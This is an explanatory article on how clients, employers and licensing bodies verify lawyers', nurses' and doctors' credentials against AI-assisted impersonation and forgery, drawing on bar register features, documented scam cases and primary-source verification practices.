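# Verifying Professional Credentials When Documents and Faces Can Be Generated

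## What a credential check has to establish

A professional credential is an institution's assurance that a particular person may do certain work, such as representing clients in court, prescribing drugs, nursing patients or witnessing the signing of a deed. Few people can judge a lawyer's or a surgeon's competence for themselves, so they rely on the judgment of the institution that granted the license. They usually see only indirect evidence of that judgment, such as a card, a letterhead, a website, a profile photo or someone's manner on a video call. Verifying a credential means tracing this evidence back to the institution, then making sure that the person presenting it is the one the institution licensed.

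Mistakes in checking credentials are expensive. The FBI says that between February 2023 and February 2024, people who had already lost money in cryptocurrency frauds reported losing over $9.9 million more to fictitious law firms. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech and video on request, has made most second-hand evidence of credentials easy to imitate.

### The parties and the three questions

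Victor Hernandez, a legal U.S. resident living in the Bronx, saw a social media advertisement in which an immigration lawyer offered, for $1,500, to help him become a citizen without taking the official exam. He called, sent copies of his documents, and paid through Zelle each time the supposed lawyer asked for more money, spending $4,820 in total. The advertisement used the likeness of Angel Leal, a real immigration lawyer in Miami who had no part in it, according to ABC7 New York's *Legal resident loses thousands seeking citizenship to AI immigration attorney* (2026). The station says the advertisement was AI-generated, and Leal says the same of the fake videos of him, but these statements don't prove that AI was used.

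Hernandez was the relying party, the person who had to decide whether to trust a credential. Leal was the holder, the person the issuer had licensed. The issuer was Florida's bar, which keeps a public register, a searchable list of license holders and their status. The transaction lacked binding, the link between a credential and the person presenting it. Leal's license was real, but nothing connected it to whoever was collecting Hernandez's money.

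Some of this vocabulary comes from digital identity standards. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of a university as issuer and a graduate as holder, and calls whoever checks the degree a verifier. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, separates the verifier from the relying party, who acts on the verifier's answer. A client hiring a lawyer online normally has to be both verifier and relying party.

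Before paying, a relying party needs the answers to three questions:

1. Does this license exist, and is it current?
2. Does it belong to the person named?
3. Is that person the one now on the phone, on the screen or in the room, and acting willingly?

The relying party can answer the first question from the issuer's records. It needs to check that the credential is current because a suspended or disbarred lawyer may still have a genuine card. To answer the second question, it compares the register entry with the name, firm and other details the person has given. The register entry alone cannot answer the third, because it describes a license holder, while the relying party is dealing with a voice, a face or a string of messages. In Hernandez's case, the answers to the first two questions would probably have been yes, and the fraud concerned only the third.

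Official guidance on checking identity follows a similar order. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* sets out three steps. Resolution gathers enough evidence to single out one real person. Validation confirms that the evidence is genuine and its details accurate by comparing them with an authoritative or credible source, such as the motor vehicle department that issued a driver's license. Verification confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the issuer gave the evidence. The British government's *How to prove and verify someone's identity* divides the work into five parts. Two of them, checking whether the claimed identity has existed over time and whether it is at high risk of fraud, have no direct counterpart in NIST's steps. The history check helps detect invented people because they usually have no history.

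Both guides, however, cover only identity. NIST expressly excludes decisions about a person's suitability or entitlement from its guidelines. An applicant can prove that she is Jane Smith without showing that Jane Smith is a nurse. A credential check therefore has to link a record of who someone is to a record of what that person may do, and several of the frauds below target that link.

Neither guide's list of steps includes checking that the person is acting willingly. This check matters most in notarization, where a signer may be real and correctly identified but under threat from someone off camera.

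### Three kinds of fraud

A fictitious professional is an invented person or firm that has no license. A stolen professional identity is a real license holder's name and number used by someone else. A wrongly issued license is a genuine license that the issuer granted on false evidence. The correct answers to the three questions differ for each, and stolen identities have two rows because impostors steal them in two ways.

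| Fraud | Current license exists? | Belongs to the person named? | Person named is the one present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious professional | No | No | No such professional exists |
| Stolen identity: license number attached to the impostor's own name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stolen identity: whole identity taken over | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrongly issued license | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "False Witness", a scam very likely run from Cambodia that promoted at least six fake law firms to people who had already lost money to fraud. The supposed lawyers offered to recover the losses, then asked for fees and deposits in advance. OpenAI could see what the accounts had asked ChatGPT to produce, so the use of AI is proven. Its investigators found no evidence of state bar licensing, and the street addresses did not appear to exist. A search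 of the right register would have exposed the invented lawyers. But the same group also impersonated real attorneys, so a relying party cannot assume that an operation uses only one kind of fraud.

Two nursing cases show different forms of stolen identity. Thomasina Amponsah applied for a job at a Maryland nursing facility in August 2019 using another woman's license number and a copied picture of that license. She also added the real nurse's surname to her own name, and the facility hired her, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The license existed, and the applicant was more or less the person named on the application. Her application was false on the second question, and the added surname made that harder to see. Leticia Gallarzo took over the identity of a nurse licensed in Michigan, made a fake license, diploma and identification documents to match, and worked at a nursing home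 between August 2022 and May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The name on her application would have matched the register, so only checking the third question could have exposed her. Prosecutors mention no AI in their accounts of either case.

A check that asks all three questions will still pass a wrongly issued license. Carleen Noreus, an operator of two nursing schools in South Florida, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over the sale of diplomas and transcripts to people who had not done the coursework or clinical training. Evidence at trial tied her to 2,956 fraudulent diplomas between April 2018 and October 2025, and about 2,274 buyers went on to pass the national nursing board examinations, which allowed them to obtain licenses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*. Here too, prosecutors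 mention no AI. A hospital that looked up one of these nurses would find a current license in the right name, and the nurse would be the person it was issued to. The problem lies in the first question, because the license exists but should not have been issued. Only a check on what the issuer relied on, in this case the school, can detect the fraud.

### What generative tools change

The supporting evidence has become easy to fake. The FBI's December 2024 public warning, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, lists generated profile photos, identification documents, official credentials, cloned voices, and videos for real-time chats with supposed authority figures. It also describes how some criminals send videos privately to "prove" that an online contact is a real person. Faking any of these once took some skill, money or risk, and relying parties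 had come to treat that difficulty as a rough guarantee.

Generative tools also remove old warning signs. They help with translation and correct the grammar and spelling mistakes that "may have raised suspicions in the past", according to *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud* from the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets. "False Witness" suggests that this help with language may matter more than forgery. OpenAI found that the scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, and that they asked for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Only a subset of the accounts made fake attorney registration records and bar association membership cards. One card carried the name of the New York State Bar Association, a voluntary society that does not license lawyers, so even a genuine card would not have shown that its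 holder was licensed.

Adonia Simpson of the American Bar Association (ABA) told Krajelis (2026), in *Need and Greed*, that immigration scammers first faked agreements for services, then notices of benefits, and more recently entire hearings on Zoom. In WLRN's *Scammers use AI to impersonate immigration attorneys to dupe immigrants* (2026), Leal says that scammers used AI to produce such hearings. That remains an allegation, and a staged call does not require AI. The Washington State Bar Association's *Scam Notices* describe video calls with false backgrounds but do not mention AI.

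The strength of a license photo as evidence depends on how much more often genuine lawyers can produce one than impostors can. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99 in 100 genuine lawyers would send a photo on request and 10 in 100 impostors could. Receiving the photo then multiplies the odds that the lawyer is genuine by 99/10, or about ten. If imitation becomes easier and 90 in 100 impostors can produce a photo, the factor falls to 99/90, or 1.1, and the photo is almost no evidence. Failure to send one would still cut the odds to a tenth, because only one genuine lawyer in 100 fails, compared with ten impostors in 100.

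In an August 2025 notice on fictitious law firms, the FBI tells people to request video verification or a photo of the law license, and to assume the firm is not legitimate if it cannot readily provide them. This advice is sound for ruling firms out, but a frightened client may well misread it to mean that any firm that sends the photo is real.

How much AI-generated content helps a fraud succeed is less certain. Across the scams and influence operations in its report, OpenAI judged that such content did not appear to be decisive on its own, and it identified targeted advertising as a key driver of one romance scam. OpenAI could not verify how much money "False Witness" took. Plain copying can also attract a following. *TikTok Lawyers Face Their AI Clones* (Rabiyah, 2026) found that an impostor TikTok account passed 100,000 followers with more than 100 videos taken from a real immigration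 lawyer.

Generating a fake credential does not, by itself, change the issuer's records. Even a flawless fake bar card adds no entry to the bar's register. Signed credentials, which are digital licenses carrying the issuer's cryptographic signature, offer similar protection because a tool that can generate an image of the license cannot produce the signature.

A register lookup has three weaknesses. First, an impostor can imitate the register as well as the card. In June 2025 the Washington State Bar Association reported an impersonator who had created a fake profile page in the bar's name, so a link or screenshot from the person being checked is only another document. Second, the records are public. Scammers collect lawyers' names and bar numbers from state bar websites, and a legitimate number lends their schemes false credibility, according to the Virginia State Bar's *Be Aware of Scam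 Involving Fake Lawyers Targeting Immigrants and Lawyers* (2026). Knowing a bar number therefore doesn't prove that it's yours. Third, issuers themselves rely on diplomas, transcripts and identity documents. If an issuer accepts a forged one, the false information enters the register through the normal process and every later lookup returns it.

### Who does the checking

In a 2025 consumer survey covered in Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services*, 89% said that whether a law firm is regulated was important when choosing one, slightly more than named reputation (86%) or price (84%). The figure does not show how many people checked.

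Impostors often seek out consumers who are poorly placed to check credentials. The Kentucky Bar Association's *Immigration Legal Services Scam Alert* describes targets who face language barriers, have little access to legal information or worry about their immigration status. Such a client may have an urgent problem, a phone to check with and only one meeting in which to decide. The client can search the register for free and make a callback, which means contacting the professional through details taken from the register rather than from the person being checked. The State Bar of California's *Avoid Legal Services Fraud* recommends both under the heading "Check, then double-check". The search addresses the first two questions, and the callback gives the consumer the best chance of answering the third.

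An employer can demand much more. NHS Employers, which publishes hiring standards for England's National Health Service, requires original identity documents, a check that they are authentic, an in-person meeting and a comparison of personal details with reliable outside sources. A hospital's credentialing office can add primary-source verification, asking the medical school or licensing board directly instead of trusting the applicant's copy. It also has dedicated staff and can withhold the post until the answers arrive. Other relying parties fall in between. A pharmacist with a prescription or a title company with a notarized deed knows the field well, but has little time and may never meet the professional named on the document.

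Institutions do not always use the better ways of checking credentials that are available to them. Amponsah admitted posing as a nurse at more than 40 Maryland facilities and received a 38-month prison sentence, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Baltimore County Woman Sentenced For Impersonating Nurses And Aggravated Identity Theft*. Those facilities could have insisted on seeing original documents and compared each name with the state's nursing records.

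The real holder of a credential often learns late that someone else is using it. The State Bar of California's *Fraud Alert* warns that lawyers whose names and numbers scammers have used to set up fake firms often face complaints from deceived "clients". The Virginia State Bar reports that in some of the Virginia cases, the lawyer learned of the impersonation only when victims asked whether the lawyer was actually handling their case.

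## Looking up a lawyer in a bar register

Searching a bar register takes a few minutes, but the client has to pick the right register first. The United States has no national register of lawyers because each state licenses its own. Picking the right one is harder for immigration clients because immigration law is federal. A lawyer licensed only in Florida may represent someone in the Bronx, and a search of New York's register would not find that lawyer. A client should therefore first ask the lawyer which state issued the license.

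### What the client types in and what comes back

People can search The Florida Bar's *Lawyer Directory* by name and narrow the results by city, county, state or country. They can also search for names that sound like the one entered, which helps a client who has only heard the name over the phone. Another option limits the results to lawyers who are eligible to practice. With that box ticked, a client can't tell a suspended lawyer from an invented one, because neither appears. A client learns more by leaving it unticked and reading the status on the entry. The search can also include deceased lawyers, whose names an impostor could use.

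A sample page from The Florida Bar's *Member Profile* lists a lawyer's standing, eligibility, bar number, office address, telephone number, county and date of admission. Below these it lists public discipline from the past ten years, with links to the Florida Supreme Court's orders. People must email or call the bar to ask about older discipline.

The status lines "Member in Good Standing" and "Eligible to Practice Law in Florida" mean different things, and the second matters more to a client. Under the rules of The Florida Bar (2025), a member in good standing can choose to become inactive. Inactive members still pay annual fees, but they may not give advice on Florida law or present themselves as able to practice there unless the bar has certified them as emeritus lawyers. A lawyer who has been disciplined can also be in good standing and eligible to practice. The lawyer on the sample page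 has both statuses and received a public reprimand with conditions in July 2025.

The bar number distinguishes lawyers who share a name. The address and phone number are more useful, because the client can compare them with those in an advertisement or a WhatsApp message. Some Florida entries also have a photo. Lawyers add the photos themselves, according to the Miami Herald's *Money, real estate, a wiped USB drive*, so a missing photo is not suspicious.

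### Who keeps the entry up to date

Each entry combines facts the issuer controls with details the lawyer supplies, and the two deserve different degrees of trust. The State Bar of California's rules, *Division 1. Licensee Record* (2007, last amended November 2024), set out this distinction most fully.

| Part of the record | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| Core record | The bar keeps basic details such as name, address, law school and admission year | The bar keeps license number, status, admission date and law school |
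| Discipline | Ten years of public cases online, older ones on request | The bar records California discipline; lawyers must report discipline imposed elsewhere |
| Contact details | Office address and telephone number | Address, telephone number and any professional website, all reported by the lawyer |
| Optional additions | Personal and professional details, which the bar does not review for accuracy | Public email address, fax number, practice area and languages |

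California lawyers must report a change of address, telephone number or website within 30 days and confirm these details every year. The bar makes anyone who fails to comply inactive, without a hearing, until they submit proof of compliance and pay the fees. An inactive lawyer may not practice, whatever the reason, but the status can reflect neglected paperwork, so a client who sees "inactive" in the register should ask about it before assuming fraud.

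The 30-day limit also means that a genuine lawyer who has just moved can lawfully have an old address on the register. Lawyers with privacy concerns may list a P.O. box, according to the State Bar of California's *Administrative Compliance* page. When a lawyer changes their own details, the bar does not automatically change those of their law corporation or partnership, which it records separately, so two official entries for the same practice can differ for innocent reasons. A mismatch is a reason to call the number on the register, and is strong evidence of fraud only if the lawyer who answers has never heard of the client.

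Discipline takes longer to reach the register because it goes through a formal process. On March 31, The Florida Bar announced in *Summaries of orders issued from February 26, 2026, to March 27, 2026* (2026) that the state's Supreme Court had disciplined eight of the bar's more than 115,000 members. The bar adds key public case files to the lawyers' profiles. The reprimand on the sample page has a reference number beginning with 2023, which suggests that about two years passed between the complaint and the order. An empty discipline section means that there is no public case from the past ten years, but the bar may still be investigating a complaint.

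### Invented lawyers and firms

A register search works best when the professional does not exist. OpenAI found that the people behind "False Witness", the fake law firm scam described earlier, sometimes presented the same supposed attorneys at several firms, with profile photos apparently taken from social media or generated with AI. They told targets that they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not recover stolen money. They also promised to charge nothing until the client had recovered everything, then asked for cryptocurrency to cover a 15% "service fee", a deposit to activate an account or a consultation fee.

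A target could have asked which state had licensed the attorney and searched that state's register for the name. A search for one of the invented attorneys would have found nobody, or a real lawyer with the same name and a different address. The operation's fake registration records were dangerous because they looked like the result of that search, and someone who has already received an official-looking record may see no reason to look for another.

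The scammers also wrote bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. A frightened client who believes such an agreement is binding can still search a register without telling anyone about the case. A search would not have exposed the scammers when they posed as real attorneys. At least one law firm they impersonated issued a public warning.

Prosecutors in Brooklyn allege that a group ran a fictitious immigration firm, CM Bufete de Abogados Consultoria Migratoria, between March 2023 and November 2025 and found its clients mainly through Facebook (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). According to the indictment, clients paid several hundred to several thousand dollars through payment apps into individuals' accounts. They then received documents with government symbols, and some of these documents cited the clients' actual pending immigration cases.

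The group also allegedly staged asylum interviews and court hearings by video, wearing judicial robes and law enforcement uniforms and sitting in front of seals and flags. They spoke Spanish to the clients, although prosecutors say that real immigration proceedings take place only in English. Some clients believed their cases were over and missed their real court dates. A judge ordered at least one of them deported, but the order was later reversed, according to *Five Defendants Charged with Impersonating Immigration Judges, Law Enforcement Officers, and Lawyers*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. The investigation identified more than $100,000 in payments. Four of the five defendants had been arrested when prosecutors announced the charges, and none has been convicted. Prosecutors do not mention AI, and the alleged scheme would not have required it.

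Clients of CM Bufete could not have checked whether its lawyers were licensed by searching for the firm's name, because American bar registers mainly list people. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's register in England and Wales also covers firms. An American client needs the full name of an individual lawyer and the state that licensed that person. According to prosecutors, none of the defendants or their identified associates held a law license anywhere in the United States, so a search for their real names or for invented ones would have found nothing. Only a real lawyer's name would have produced a match, and prosecutors do not say that the group used one.

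Even after paying, the client could have made a second check by asking the immigration court, through contact details found independently, whether the case was still open and when the next hearing was. The client would have learned that the staged hearing had changed nothing. The missed hearings did more harm than the lost fees, and a register search alone would not have revealed the real hearing dates.

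Roy, D'Annunzio and McSwane (2026) report in *Immigration Scams Surged as Trump’s Sweeps Lured Desperate People to Eager Defrauders* that Jasmir Urbina, an asylum-seeker from Nicaragua living in New Orleans, clicked on a Facebook post advertising Catholic Charities, a real and well-known aid organization. The post led her to a WhatsApp contact called "Susan Millan", an apparently invented lawyer who claimed to have a law degree and whose photo showed a small library in the background. Urbina paid nearly $10,000 and attended a five-minute virtual hearing with a man in a green uniform. The firm was phony, and the United States later deported her.

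A law degree alone does not license someone to practice, so Urbina could have asked where Millan was licensed and searched that bar register for the name. Finding nobody would not quite have proved fraud, because the Department of Justice accredits some people who are not lawyers to represent immigrants through recognized nonprofits, and bar registers do not include them. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Immigration Scam Surge Threatens Clients and Legal Providers* advises people to verify both the person and the organization. Urbina could have checked the organization by calling Catholic Charities on a number from its own website, and would presumably have learned that it had no such lawyer. A Catholic Charities worker told Roy and colleagues that scammers use AI "pretty effectively", but that general remark does not show that anyone used it on Urbina.

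### Real lawyers' names and numbers

A scammer who uses a real lawyer's name and bar number will pass the same search. In May 2026, as described earlier, the Virginia State Bar warned about scammers who harvest names and bar numbers from state bar websites. It asked lawyers to tell clients to use its search tools instead of trusting credentials from someone who contacts them unexpectedly. That advice helps against forged cards and invented names, but not when a client searches for a harvested number, because the bar's website will show that the number belongs to a lawyer in good standing.

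According to *Immigration Fraud Alert*, published by LMICK, an insurer of Kentucky lawyers, the Kentucky Bar Association also issued an alert. The description of the harvesting matches Virginia's almost word for word, so the two notices probably have a common source. The notices show that both bars took the problem seriously, but they are weak evidence that investigators in each state discovered it separately.

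According to the Washington State Bar Association, an impersonator in June 2025 made a fake bar card and a fake register profile, and set up a text messaging account in a real lawyer's name. The impersonator asked for $3,000 to handle an asylum case and sent payment instructions on a fake American Bar Association card. Like the New York State Bar Association, the ABA does not license lawyers. A client who searched the official directory would have found the real lawyer, listed with the same bar number as on the forged card.

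Three months later the bar reported a scam aimed at a detained person's relatives, who spoke limited English. The scammers asked them to send an "attorney" $1,000 for bail and gave them fake documents for a hearing in another state. The documents named a real Washington lawyer as defense counsel. A search of the register would have confirmed that lawyer's name and number too. The relatives could have discovered the scam by calling the lawyer at the phone number in the register or by asking the court whether the hearing existed.

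By June 2026 the bar was warning of a growing number of such scams, in which fraudsters took names, numbers and directory listings from public sources. It told the public to use its official directory and not to rely on telephone numbers, social media accounts or documents from the person making contact. This advice goes further than looking up the number, because it also covers where the client gets the contact details.

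A client who follows a link to a bar register may be searching an imitation. In December 2025, lawyers in Washington received emails impersonating the bar's executive director, from addresses that began with the bar's real domain name but ended with someone else's. Web addresses can mislead in the same way. The part that identifies the owner comes at the end of the site name, just before the first single slash, so an address can begin with a bar's name and still lead to a stranger's site. A client can avoid this by going to the register through the state court's website or by typing in an address from an official publication.

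#### Andrea Jacoski

Andrea Jacoski is associate director of the immigration clinic at the University of Miami School of Law. She learned that someone was using her identity when she received a WhatsApp message asking to discuss a payment plan, Krajelis reports. The request struck her as odd because her practice is limited. Someone had forged a University of Miami identity card and business cards with her Florida Bar number. By then, some people had already consulted the impostor, and others had paid. Ordinary design software can produce such cards, and any use of AI is an assumption.

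A victim who checked the number on the card would have found Jacoski's real entry in the Florida register. The entry would have correctly answered the first two questions and reassured the victim, because the license existed and belonged to the woman named on the card. To answer the third, the victim could have called Jacoski using the contact details in the register or asked the university's switchboard for the clinic. She would have said that she had no such client.

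#### Mohammad Saleem

Mohammad Saleem is an immigration attorney with a large following on TikTok. Rabiyah found 21 accounts that used his name, likeness or videos to attract viewers, and 16 of them were still active in October 2026. One had more than 90,000 followers at its peak in May 2025, when Saleem's own account had 160,000. Saleem began reporting the impostor account in August 2024, and it was still online in April 2026. Some people had paid impostors hundreds of dollars before becoming his clients.

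In February 2024 Saleem posted a video warning about fake accounts. One of the impostors then used that video to make an AI-generated one, in which Saleem's likeness told viewers to contact him at a WhatsApp number unconnected to him. Rabiyah's article shows the original and the copy side by side, which is much better evidence of AI use than a victim's impression that something looked artificial. But most of what the article describes needed no AI, including the large account that reposted his real videos.

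When a reporter contacted that account, its operator asked for a $300 consultation fee, payable to a Zelle account in the name of Terry Bradshaw, a famous former football quarterback. A client could have used the register to confirm that Mohammad Saleem was a lawyer, but not to find out who ran the TikTok account. The name on the payment request was a better clue. Saleem says that impostors also copied his address, so an address that matched the register would have proved little. Calling the phone number in the register would have reached his real office.

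#### Angel Ariel Bermudez

Fake hearings have also spread beyond immigration. In August 2026 the Florida Bar described a national scheme that used fake online workers' compensation hearings, which supposedly awarded people benefits if they first made a payment. The scheme appears to have used the identity of Angel Ariel Bermudez, a Miami lawyer, according to WorkCompCentral's *State Bar Reports Attorney Impersonated in Ongoing Fraud Scheme* (2026). In May a man called Bermudez to say he was waiting for their appointment at the lawyer's Tampa office, though Bermudez has no office there.

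The man also sent Bermudez an image that appears to be AI-generated, though this hasn't been proved. If Bermudez had searched the register for the name, he would have found a real lawyer with an address in Miami, a sign that something was wrong with the appointment in Tampa. His call put him in touch with the person whose identity the scammers were using, which the register entry could not do, but he made it only after he had arrived for the appointment.

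#### What an address can reveal

An older kind of fraud shows the value of comparing addresses. Someone registered a fictitious firm with the state using a young Florida lawyer's name, according to Florida Bar News' *Scam artist creates fake e-filing account in real lawyer's name*, which does not mention AI. The firm's address was across the state from the lawyer's real practice. The impostor also opened an electronic court filing account and took more than $130,000 left over from a foreclosure. The bar learned of the fraud through a complaint that the lawyer had failed to hand over the money.

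Anyone who looked up that firm in the state's company records would have found it, because the thief had registered it. The bar register, which was harder to falsify, listed the real lawyer, presumably at the real office, so comparing the two records could have exposed the fraud. A company registration shows only that someone filed the paperwork, not that the firm's lawyer has a license.

How well a name search protects clients depends on how many impostors use made-up names and how many use the names of real lawyers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 out of 100 impostors use made-up names and 40 use real lawyers' names. If every client searches the right register, the search stops 60 impostors. If 90 of the 100 later use real names, it stops only ten, even though the register is as accurate as before. Switching to real names costs impostors nothing, because the register is also a free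 list of names to copy. Calling the lawyer using the contact details in the register protects against both kinds of impostor, provided those details are correct.

### Changing the register itself

In October 2023 the Law Society of Kenya, the country's professional body for lawyers, announced that a man calling himself Brian N. Mwenda had taken over the account of a real advocate, Brian Mwenda Ntwiga. International coverage focused on the claim that the man had won 26 court cases without a license. Law Gazette's *Kenya divided by 'fake' lawyer who kept winning cases* reports this as a claim, and nobody appears to have established the number. The account takeover matters more here, and the Law Society itself has described it.

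The Law Society of Kenya's *Statement on Brian Njagi Mwenda* (2023) gives preliminary findings. Ntwiga joined the bar in August 2022, and the society copied his details from the admissions system and opened an account for him with his correct email address. Ntwiga left it unused because he was working at the Attorney General's office and did not need the practising certificate required for private practice. According to the society, the impostor found an advocate whose status was inactive and told its staff that he could not pay for a certificate because the account's email details were wrong, and the staff gave him access.

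He then changed the profile picture and the workplace, applied for a practising certificate and paid the fee. The society did not issue one, because he had not supplied further documents, including a certificate of business incorporation. Ntwiga discovered the problem in September 2023, when he could not log in to apply for his own certificate. He reported it on September 28, and the society's technical staff found that the email address on the account was not his.

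The society says its portal "was not compromised". That is fair if it means that nobody broke through the software's defenses, but it would hardly reassure a client, because an outsider persuaded the staff to hand over a real lawyer's account and put his own picture on it. None of this required AI, and the society does not suggest that he used any.

While the changes lasted, the profile showed a real advocate's name next to the impostor's picture and workplace. Anyone who compared the picture with the man in front of them would have found a match. A photo on a register normally helps with binding, but this one would have tied the license to the wrong man. If the client had contacted the listed workplace, the impostor might well have answered.

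The impostor could change only part of his record. He had no practising certificate, because the society controlled that entry and asked for evidence before altering it. A client who checked for a current certificate, and refused to go ahead without one, would have been safe from him. California and Florida also let lawyers supply or add some of their own details while the bar keeps the core record. Clients should rely most on facts that a lawyer cannot edit, such as status and admission date, and trust a photo or telephone number only as far as the issuer controls changes to it.

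Kenya also had a second record. The Chief Justice admits advocates, and the courts have handled admissions through a separate system since 2022, according to the Judiciary of Kenya. The impostor changed details in the society's portal, and the society does not report any change to the courts' system. When an email address or workplace suddenly changes, an issuer can compare it with a second record that staff maintain separately. The society found the change only because the real holder tried to log in. An automatic alert to his old email address, one of the remedies discussed later, could have warned him much sooner.

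The society announced a review of how its staff change members' login details and asked police investigators to find the man. It had already planned to give advocates more control over their accounts through an online application for a more secure identity card. Giving holders more control helps only if the issuer can tell them from impostors when someone reports a lost login. Unused accounts need particular care because their owners will not notice a change.

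### How common the frauds are

The best available figures cover immigration scams in general, including those by people who impersonated federal officers as well as by fake attorneys. Roy and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received about 960 complaints of immigration scams a year from the start of 2021 until the 2024 election. In 2025 the FTC received nearly 2,000.

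Complaints can double because there are more scams, more people need help, or victims have become more willing to report. Demand for help is large. US immigration courts had more than 3.3 million active cases at the end of February 2026, and only about a third of immigrants had a lawyer when judges issued deportation orders, according to Syracuse University figures cited in The Space Coast Rocket's *Florida Bar Warns of Scammers Impersonating Real Attorneys to Defraud Immigrants*. There was roughly one complaint in 2025 for every 1,650 of those active cases. The true rate of fraud is probably higher, since many victims never complain.

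Immigrants have strong reasons not to report fraud. Local police increasingly work with federal immigration authorities, so a victim who reports a crime may fear arrest, according to Mother Jones' *The Scammers Profiting off Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026). By April 2026, the ABA's Commission on Immigration had documented just over a dozen reports of fraud since the previous summer. Angel Leal, the Miami lawyer whose likeness appeared in the advertisement that Victor Hernandez answered, told ABC7 New York that he and others had taken down close to 8,000 fake profile videos, possibly more. Neither number measures how many people were defrauded, because victims may not come forward and one scammer can post hundreds of videos, each of which may deceive many people or nobody.

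It is unknown how many of the complaints involved AI. The complaint figures alone can't show whether AI caused the increase in 2025, because the increase coincided with a sharp rise in immigration enforcement, which gave scammers more frightened people to target. Generative tools were already widely available in 2023 and 2024, which are part of the earlier period with the lower average, although an average over almost four years could hide an increase toward the end. The Space Coast Rocket reports that Adonia Simpson of the ABA gives both explanations, saying that fear of enforcement has pushed people to seek quick solutions and that AI has made fake videos, photos and contracts more convincing.

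## How doctors and nurses are licensed and credentialed

Hospital patients rarely choose who treats them, so they usually can't look the person up first and must depend on checks that several institutions have already made. A school confirms the training, an examination body reports the scores, a state board grants the license, and an employer reviews these credentials before putting someone on a ward. Each institution relies on the checks before its own, so an early error can go unnoticed and affect a patient.

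### From application to license

State medical boards license American doctors. A doctor can have the Federation Credentials Verification Service (FCVS) collect evidence of their credentials and send it to the boards that need it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, runs the service and lists what it collects in *Credentials Verification Process*.

| Evidence | Where it comes from |
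|---|---|
| Identity | The applicant sends a notarized form with a copy of a birth certificate or passport, and a notarized affidavit with a photograph |
| Medical degree | The school supplies a transcript, certifies the diploma and has its dean or another authorized person complete a form |
| Residency and other training | Accredited programs in the United States and Canada confirm it |
| Examination results | The examination bodies supply official transcripts, and FCVS refuses copies from the applicant |
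| Earlier licenses and discipline | The Federation's own database of physicians |

FCVS then audits the file and reports any discrepancy between the application and the sources. The board makes the decision, without a recommendation from FCVS. Hospitals can receive a profile too, but without the examination transcripts.

The identity evidence is the weakest part of the file because it comes through the applicant. A notary, an official who witnesses signatures, checks the applicant's identity before the evidence goes to the service. If an impostor convinced the notary that they were a real doctor, the medical school would truthfully confirm the real doctor's degree.

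Nurses follow a similar path. They must graduate from a program that a state board has approved and pass a national licensing examination. In Florida, applicants must provide official transcripts before they can take the examination. Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, an agreement among 43 states, a nurse with a multistate license can work in any of them without applying again. So if one board mistakenly gives this license to an unqualified applicant, that person can treat patients in dozens of other states.

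### Asking the school

Primary-source verification means confirming a qualification directly with the body that granted it. To verify a diploma, a board asks the school whether its records show that the person enrolled, completed the courses and graduated. A forged diploma adds nothing to those records, so its quality doesn't matter. If the board only inspects the diploma, a skilled forgery can pass.

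The Texas Board of Nursing's *Imposter Alerts* (2025) show how much depends on this step. They describe a woman who applied for a Texas license as a graduate of the University of Phoenix. The university replied that it could not verify that she had ever attended, and in January 2022 Texas told her that it had refused the license. Two years later she applied in New Mexico with false University of Phoenix transcripts. New Mexico gave her a multistate license on June 5, 2024, and five days later she was working at a dialysis center in Lubbock, Texas.

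She stayed until late November, when New Mexico concluded that the transcripts were fraudulent, and she surrendered her license. The Texas board doesn't explain how the transcripts reached the state, or whether anyone in New Mexico contacted the university before licensing her. A call to the university or the Texas board would probably have stopped her. Texas has referred the case for prosecution and does not mention AI.

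Some boards choose not to check with the school for certain applicants. According to the Oregon Medical Board's *Primary Source Verification* (2025), the board verifies education directly or receives verified records from FCVS, with two exceptions. Since 2009, doctors who already practice in another state have been able to use a faster route, and they may have supplied copies of their diplomas and training certificates for it. Spouses and domestic partners of military personnel transferred to Oregon may also submit a copy of the diploma.

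Oregon's faster route is reasonable if another state has already contacted the applicant's medical school, but the Oregon license does not show whether that happened. A hospital that treats every Oregon license as proof that the board contacted the school will be wrong about some of its doctors. An exception meant for honest applicants needs its own safeguards because fraudsters "look for the easiest entry routes", according to *Fraud Detection Guidance for Employers and Educators* from NCSBN, the association of American nursing boards.

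### Making sure the school is the one answering

Asking the school to confirm a credential works only if the school itself replies. An applicant can supply a false email address for the registrar, the official who keeps student records, and then write the registrar's answer. Someone can also spoof an email, making it appear to come from an address they don't control. Herckis and Tse note in *AI-enabled fraud detection, prevention, and perpetration in nursing credential evaluation* that as records move from paper to digital, evaluators must learn to detect spoofed email as well as false seals and signatures.

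A board can start by taking the school's contact details from an accreditor or education ministry instead of from the application. It then checks the domain, the part of the sender's email address after the @ sign. Mail software can test whether the domain's owner authorized the server that sent the message. This catches crude spoofing but not a lookalike domain, because the impostor owns that domain and can authorize any server. Someone still has to compare the domain with the official one, letter by letter. Even if they match, an outsider may have sent the message using a real employee's stolen password.

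Portals make these kinds of fraud harder. CGFNS International evaluates the credentials of health workers trained abroad and reports to more than 100 regulators. According to its *Credentials Fraud Detection and Prevention*, it accepts records only from the schools, licensing boards and professional associations that issued them. Its staff vet each institution before letting it use the portal. Every six months, the institution must confirm which employees may submit records, which limits how long a former employee's account can stay open. Institutions must also write to CGFNS through the portal or from their official email addresses.

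FCVS accepts electronic transcripts through four exchange services, including Parchment and the National Student Clearinghouse. The applicant can order the transcript and name FCVS as the recipient without handling the document.

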